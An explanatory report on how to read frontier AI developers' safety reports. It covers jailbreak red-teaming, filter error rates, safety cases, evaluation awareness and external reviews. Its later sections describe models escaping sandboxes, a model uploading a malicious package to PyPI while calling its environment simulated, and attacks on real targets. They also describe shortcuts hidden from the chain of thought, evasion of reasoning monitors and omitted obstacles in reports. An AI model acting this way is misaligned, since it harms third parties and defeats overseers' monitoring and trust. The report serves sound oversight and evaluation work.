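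Anthropic responded by temporarily widening the safety margin, so the filters also block requests that are only near the forbidden area. It had already done this for Fable 5.1, accepting that the filters would block some harmless and borderline work. Readers cannot tell from this description how wide the margin is, how many attacks it would stop or what would justify ending it. Because the wider margin is temporary, Anthropic could narrow it later and raise the residual risk without releasing a new model.

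For alignment risk, Anthropic carries over the "low" rating from its August 2026 Risk Report. That report classifies misalignment by whether Anthropic knows about it and how widespread it is. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in certain situations.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to cause harm unnoticed. It then claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. If these claims are wrong, monitoring and other controls might still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considers this likely for known and context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive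 misalignment. Finally, it claims that it has considered enough threats and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment were 2%, and controls had a 60% chance of preventing the resulting catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the remaining risk would be 4%. Anthropic's controls are weakest against this kind of misalignment, so the remaining risk depends heavily on whether it is in fact "very unlikely".

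Anthropic supports those words with four narrower claims. Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. The specific processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it. Finally, the alignment assessment makes it unlikely that the models have it. Each claim is weaker than the conclusion, but together they can reasonably support it if the four bodies of evidence are largely independent.

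But the four reasons could share a flaw. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists as a limitation, they might have behaved well both in the assessment and in tests of earlier models because they recognised that they were being tested. Together, the reasons would then be weaker evidence than if they were independent. Readers cannot check how far Anthropic allowed for this overlap.

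On 24 July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had already given Claude Fable 5 that rating. Three weeks later, the Risk Report of 14 August raised the company's overall assessment to low, so the earlier rating of Fable 5 no longer held. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to change the rating when the evidence changed, but readers also need to know what rating would have stopped a release.

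### Evidence that safeguards work

Anthropic's report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was an early example of using test results and safeguards to justify a release. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It therefore had to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

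The report focused on the "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works for many different requests and so could help someone through a whole weapons project, not just one question. Anthropic described how it would make such bypasses hard to find, detect the ones that people used, and improve its defences in response. The protections it lists for Opus 5 follow the same pattern. They include real-time filters, access controls for customers who are exempt from the filters, rewards for reporting bypasses, intelligence on possible attackers, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security for the weights.

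One kind of evidence is how hard people have tried to break the safeguards. In research that Anthropic published in early 2025 on the filters behind these protections, testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. If testers find bypasses at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000*r*). Setting this chance at 5% gives

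*r* = −ln(0.05) / 3000 ≈ 1/1000

so the result is compatible with one success per 1,000 hours of work. At that rate, ten attackers who each spent 100 hours would have about a 63% chance of succeeding.

The calculation assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers and face the same filters. Anthropic later put a version with fewer mistaken refusals online as a public challenge, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. A report should therefore state the testers' skill, incentives and access as well as their hours, and which version they attacked.

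Filter error rates are a second kind of evidence. A false negative is a dangerous request that the filter misses, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a very small false-positive rate can affect many people. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million conversations are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of these and blocks 0.1% of the rest stops 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of dangerous conversations but blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, it stops nine more dangerous conversations and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

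Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the nine conversations could be, which is why developers accept more false positives in biology than for minor harms. It also explains why Anthropic wanted to reduce its false-positive rate before narrowing the margin on Opus 5.5. The false-negative rate is harder to establish, because a developer can measure it on requests its own staff wrote, but attackers look for requests the staff did not think of.

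The severity of known bypasses matters as well as their number. A trick that gets one vague answer is less serious than one that anyone can copy to get reliable, detailed help with a whole project. Anthropic's statement that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak is therefore informative, but it doesn't rule out less serious ones, and its value depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

All these figures describe a filter that is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company first released models with them, until April 2026. The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic published its ASL-3 report. Even a filter that performed perfectly in every test would not have protected these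 chats. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Contractors are a smaller group than the public and the developer knows more about them, so the number of chats somewhat overstates the danger. But the case shows that reports need evidence of what share of a model's use passes through each safeguard, which users are exempt, and how the developer would notice if a filter stopped running.

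The last kind of evidence is about the security of the model's weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so these safeguards are little use if the weights are poorly protected. Anthropic's 2025 report described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than two days to copy a two-terabyte file, which gives staff time to notice.

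Developers can publish less about security than about filters, because details of the defences would help a thief. Readers therefore usually learn which attackers a developer means to keep out, but get no evidence that its defences would work. Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 security to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind has raised its standard for models that could be misused, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The standard now adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to Security Level 2, which the research organisation RAND defined.

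### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, its policy gave the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the final decision on thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI separates advice from decisions more formally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can reject, so the group can record a concern but cannot itself stop a release.

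On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its highest threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer argue that its model was below that threshold, so it had to justify the release through stronger safeguards.

The Critical threshold also applies during development, so a developer that waits for confirmation that a model has reached it could protect the model too late. But the developer may need the finished model to find out how capable it is. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach the threshold, then ran more tests before confirming that it had.

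OpenAI had already announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

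Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

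The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can easily use another. But several developers with similar clauses could lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly ahead of the weakest. A second dangerous model can also add to the risk, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or better at some step of an attack. A developer that used the clause would have to defend a claim about its competitor's model as well as its own, and its published tests might provide little evidence about the competitor's.

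Google DeepMind's framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as areas of severe risk, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Under version 2 of the framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed the company's plans for responding to a model that came close to a critical level. If a model reached a critical level, a governance body also had to approve a safety case, or structured argument for its safety, before general release. Version 3, from September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that had reached advanced critical levels in machine-learning research.

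Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which come before the critical levels. When a risk becomes significant, the company now begins a proportionate assessment and adds protections without waiting for the model to reach a critical level. Acting earlier reduces the problem of late findings that OpenAI faced with Astra. One tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to work against its developer unnoticed. Someone judging a newer model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, against version 3.1 would want to know whether it had reached a tracked level as well as a critical one.

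### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. The writer breaks a main claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A good safety case also lists what would defeat the argument and identifies the decision it is meant to support.

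In 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that a model could not cause severe harm this way without stealth and situational awareness, and that the Gemini models they tested had too little of either. This is rule-out reasoning. Critics can dispute the claim that both abilities are necessary or the tests that measure them, and in either case they know which conclusion would lose its support. Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its August Risk Report has much of the same structure.

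OpenAI first applied the idea of safety cases to training. In September 2026 its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

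In November OpenAI introduced safety cases as part of a wider system, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each stage needs a different argument. During research, the main claim is that the model cannot escape its isolated test environment, so OpenAI runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. For use by staff, the evidence comes from alignment tests and close monitoring. After release, the safeguards must also withstand misuse by a very large number of people.

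A model card published at release only has to justify public use of the model, so it may come too late to address the risks of training and internal use. OpenAI's reviews cover these earlier stages. They also require the company to decide what evidence it needs before each step, while it can still change its plans.

Suppose the main claim in a developer's safety case is that releasing a model will not materially help novices make a biological weapon. This depends on at least three smaller claims, that the filters stop dangerous requests, that they run on all the traffic that needs them, and that nobody can steal the weights. Red-teaming hours and error rates support only the first. A list of results could contain dozens of such figures without anyone noticing that the second claim had no evidence. In a safety case the gap would be visible, and someone would have had a reason to check whether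 the filters were running on contractors' chats.

A developer can still leave a necessary claim out of a safety case, and the clear structure may make a weak argument look more rigorous than it is. Anthropic's Risk Report includes, as a separate step, the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives readers a reason to look for missing threats. The people who write a safety case also usually want the project to go ahead, so the case needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

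## Reporting misaligned behaviour when a model suspects a test

Developers also report how a model tends to behave, because dangerous-capability tests do not show whether an agent with access to a company's files would do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic covers this in its alignment assessments, and first included a detailed one in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also contains an alignment assessment and an analysis of how people might lose control of a model.

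The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards before Anthropic released the model in November 2026. AISI told the model to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Because the 45% leaves out the refusals, it measures the model's ability to escape rather than its tendency to try.

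Anthropic's own test measured the model's tendency to escape by giving it ordinary work in a deliberately weakened sandbox, without telling it to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model can become better at escaping but less inclined to do so, so a report that covered only ability or only tendency would mislead readers.

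### Workplace tasks, audits and internal activity

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's sandbox test. Each scenario combines a routine task, a flaw in the sandbox and something outside it that would help the agent finish. The test measures separately whether the agent reaches outside and what it does there. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Readers therefore need to know which of the two steps a percentage counts. If Mythos 5.2 reached outside in a fifth of scenarios, for example, the 3.1% would mean that it used what it found in about one in six of those.

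The result also depends on the setup. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried several simple protections, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and found that they could reduce how much it reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A business that gives its agents clear rules might therefore see much less of this behaviour than in the test, while one with weaker sandboxes and vaguer instructions might see more.

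OpenAI also uses simulated workplace tasks. Its announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions in these tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who does not know that a file was missing may rely on an unsupported conclusion. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

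Audits cover many more situations in less depth. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic ran 2,300 audit sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or about two per scenario, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter. If a scenario triggers a certain behaviour one time in 20, two sessions have about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95²). Audits are therefore better at finding common problems, or rare ones that many scenarios can trigger, than at ruling out a problem in one situation.

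Besides audits, Anthropic's staff examine transcripts from training and pilot use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the order of the Mythos 5.2 card, shows that the card also has a section on how the model behaves when a task is impossible. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Interpretability tools translate some of these numbers into recognisable concepts. Researchers can sometimes use these tools to detect that a model is treating a situation as a test, even when the model hasn't written that it suspects one.

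### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The summary also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

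OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-6.2 Astra. The model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to a passage from the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two findings are more worrying together, because a developer that doubts its test results would want to rely more on monitoring.

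Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower than AISI's because it counts only transcripts in which internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the readings show this connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two organisations also used different scenarios, so the gap between AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% does not show how many suspicions affected behaviour.

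Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving but considers the possibility of a test in 96% of them. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. By the calculation used earlier for failed attempts, 40 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. The table shows how this upper limit changes with the share of runs that a reader sets aside.

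| Share of clean runs set aside | Runs left | Highest misbehaviour rate compatible with them (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | 7% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

Further increases in awareness matter because, as the last row shows, even a rise from 96% to 99% removes three-quarters of the remaining evidence.

The 7% figure is based on treating the other 960 runs as worthless, which is too pessimistic. A model may raise the idea of a test in one sentence, dismiss it and carry on as it would have anyway. Even a model that is certain it is in a test may behave normally. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is observing it.

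In other ways the calculation is too generous. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the 40 unsuspecting runs are typical of real work, but those runs may have raised no suspicion because they were short or easy. It also counts a run as unsuspecting whenever the model wrote nothing about a test. Anthropic noted in the Mythos 5 card that models do not always put such awareness into words, so the true number could be below 40.

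UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and called this the most encouraging finding of its tests. But it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### Which way suspicion changes behaviour

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Suspicion can also make the rate too high, if a model does something harmful only because it believes that nothing around it is real. A developer could use this second possibility to excuse a bad result, and Anthropic at first interpreted several incidents roughly this way.

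In these incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

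The evidence for this change came partly from resampling, in which researchers returned to a point in the transcript, edited the information the model saw and ran it again from there. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task, and calls this biased reasoning.

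Something similar happened in AISI's own cyber tests of Mythos 5, for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

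Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Suspicion of a test then makes good behaviour less reassuring without excusing bad behaviour. This uneven standard is reasonable for a release decision, because a model willing to do harm whenever it persuades itself that nothing is real may do the same after release, when some real situations will also look artificial.

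XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether its successors improved because of better training or greater awareness of the evaluation. In one of Anthropic's replications, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

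Anthropic bases its case for training on a separate test of biased reasoning that it had kept out of training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the rate further. This is direct evidence that training can help, but it does not show how much of the drop from 80% to 30% came from training. Anthropic also did not find a single root cause of the bias.

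To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only whether it suspects a test. If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs when it suspected a test and 4% of otherwise identical runs when it did not, a report could adjust its conclusion accordingly. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card, arguing that Anthropic measures how common evaluation awareness is but gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict as a result.

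Tests can also miss misaligned behaviour because they don't cover the situations in which it occurs. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged it roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests, and its audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the incidents. Anthropic attributes this partly to never having tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one, and the Mythos 5.2 card includes a test of whether the model would publish harmful content to public package repositories. These tests help with known problems, but Anthropic expects other gaps to remain.

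### Training facts that readers need

Much of the evidence in an alignment assessment comes from reading a model's chain of thought, so readers need to know whether training might have taught the model to leave things out of it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described such a case at Google. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such a penalty can lead the model to take fewer shortcuts or to write less about the ones it takes, and either change reduces the penalty.

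The second effect was clearly present. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, according to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Counting only the shortcuts that the model mentions could be misleading. Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start. It would have mentioned about 89 of them. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. The number mentioned would have fallen by about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%. Counting only the associated words would show an even larger apparent improvement.

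Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning removed from view, in which the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

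The disclosure is valuable because nobody outside the company could have discovered the fault by reading the model's outputs. A report on any model with a visible chain of thought should state whether a grader could see the reasoning during training, how much of the training this affected and whether the developer intended it. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a clean chain of thought reflects good behaviour or training that discouraged the model from mentioning bad behaviour. Some of Anthropic's documents address the subject, including the Claude Opus 4.5 card, which has a changelog entry on the company's practice of not training on the chain of thought.

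Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such mistake, because a model that can do more work without writing it out leaves readers less to check. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its steps, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six, 凤凰网科技 reports.

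Developers may also lack a relevant test when they write a report. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, but the benchmark that measures this did not exist when Google released the model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

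### Internal activity and real use as further evidence

Developers have responded by looking for evidence that depends less on what a model writes in a test, most directly in the model's internal activity. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of evaluations significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic looked for further evidence in the model's internal representations.

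Counts of what a model writes can be misleading. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being in an evaluation than Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the online summary of that card, Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Clear cases appeared mainly in scenarios that were extreme, such as one in which the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or that were meant to suggest a test. More realistic scenarios might therefore reduce the problem somewhat.

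Internal readings also have weaknesses. In Anthropic's investigation of the PyPI incident, they only weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on how well the tools translate internal activity and how well the judge links it to a choice. Follow-up questions are no substitute for internal readings, since Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about the incident and was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

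A model has less reason to suspect a test while it is doing someone's actual work, so Anthropic includes behaviour from pilot use in its cards. With Mythos Preview, the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours still emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should put more weight on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before release.

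A pilot is usually too short to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 sessions, a pilot of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including a case, while a service with a million sessions a day would produce about ten cases a day. Staff may also use a model differently from the public. Even if the pilot does include a bad session, someone has to notice it among the ordinary ones.

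Anthropic's first search of its own records for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search is more reassuring than the first, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

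## Outside testers and reviewers

Outsiders can test a model, review the developer's evidence and reasoning, or audit whether the company kept the commitments in its safety framework. Developers may call all of this external evaluation, but each kind of work confirms something different. For example, METR can check Anthropic's account of what its models did by reading the company's transcripts, which is different from running new tests.

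A tester can confirm what one version of a model did under certain conditions. For example, SecureBio ran the virology test on GPT-6.2 Astra itself, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI for the score. But a tester usually has to trust the developer's claim that the version it received matches the one customers will use.

A reviewer reads the developer's argument, often with unpublished material, and can confirm that the conclusion follows from the evidence and that the redactions hide nothing important. It is harder for a reviewer to establish that the evidence is accurate. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave METR its estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, adjusted for better algorithms. METR used the estimates but could not directly verify them.

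An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, such as the company's own framework or a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were not running on contractors' chats, a fault that a test of the filters would not reveal. Most outside assessments are much less thorough and rely on public information and products.

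The same organisation may do several of these jobs, so its name in a system card isn't enough to show what it did. METR, for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What a reader needs to know about an outside result

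Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of the context that should accompany an evaluation. They drew it from 25 earlier works and refined it through interviews with ten experts. The list has six headings:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date
- how they ran the evaluation and interpreted the scores
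- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how others can request corrections.

Under every heading, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A developer could include all this in a system card instead of publishing a separate document.

The length of a tester's access affects how much a series of failed attempts can show. Suppose each attempt at a task takes eight hours and a tester can run five at once. Three days of access allow 45 attempts. If all of them fail, the model could still succeed up to about 6% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for failed attempts. With three weeks of access and 315 failed attempts, that limit falls to about 1%. If a report says only that an outside tester saw no success, readers can't tell which limit applies.

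Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. A report received 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Only seven reports specified the evaluators' resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about people who provided human baselines rather than the evaluators. None stated what would make its findings obsolete.

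Outside testers were no more open than the developers about selection and payment. The sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on this item. The testers had little official guidance, since only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for this information, and only two called for information about access and resources.

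The scores are coarse and now fairly old, and they measure only how openly evaluators reported their work. A report could earn full marks for the item on review by openly explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The six headings also leave out whether the developer could block publication and whether the findings arrived in time to affect the release, both of which matter for safety reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments

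METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Over about ten weeks, METR read the report without redactions, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the alignment assessment. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic's evaluations could miss it.

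METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that nobody could check from the public report. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that it had not penalised the model for mentioning deception in its chain of thought. METR may not publish the answers, but it tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before finishing its review, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but comparing a company's answers with what its staff independently believe is a promising method for audits.

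METR's questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR knew to ask because Anthropic had privately given it relevant information.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the review's answers to the questions a reader would ask.

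| Question | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|
| What did METR review? | Anthropic's draft of 11 February 2026, with a separate review of the 3 March revision |
| What access did it have? | The text without its five redactions, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| How long did it take? | Three weeks |
| Did Anthropic pay for it? | The review does not say |
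| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes. It could also redact sensitive details, and METR reworded one minor point |
| Could the findings affect the release? | No, the model was already public. Anthropic did revise its report |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had considered eight ways Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR fully agreed that five added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

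One major objection was to the alignment assessment. METR thought the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and METR knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. The other major objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

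Private information did not always make METR more confident. Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the published results suggested. The disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Monitoring a random tenth of sessions would give the company only a 10% chance of including a one-off incident.

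METR's third review, on automated research, was much more critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on the survey, reporting that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first given answers that implied higher risk. When Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers, but one never directly answered the question, as METR (2026) noted in its summary of the original review. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

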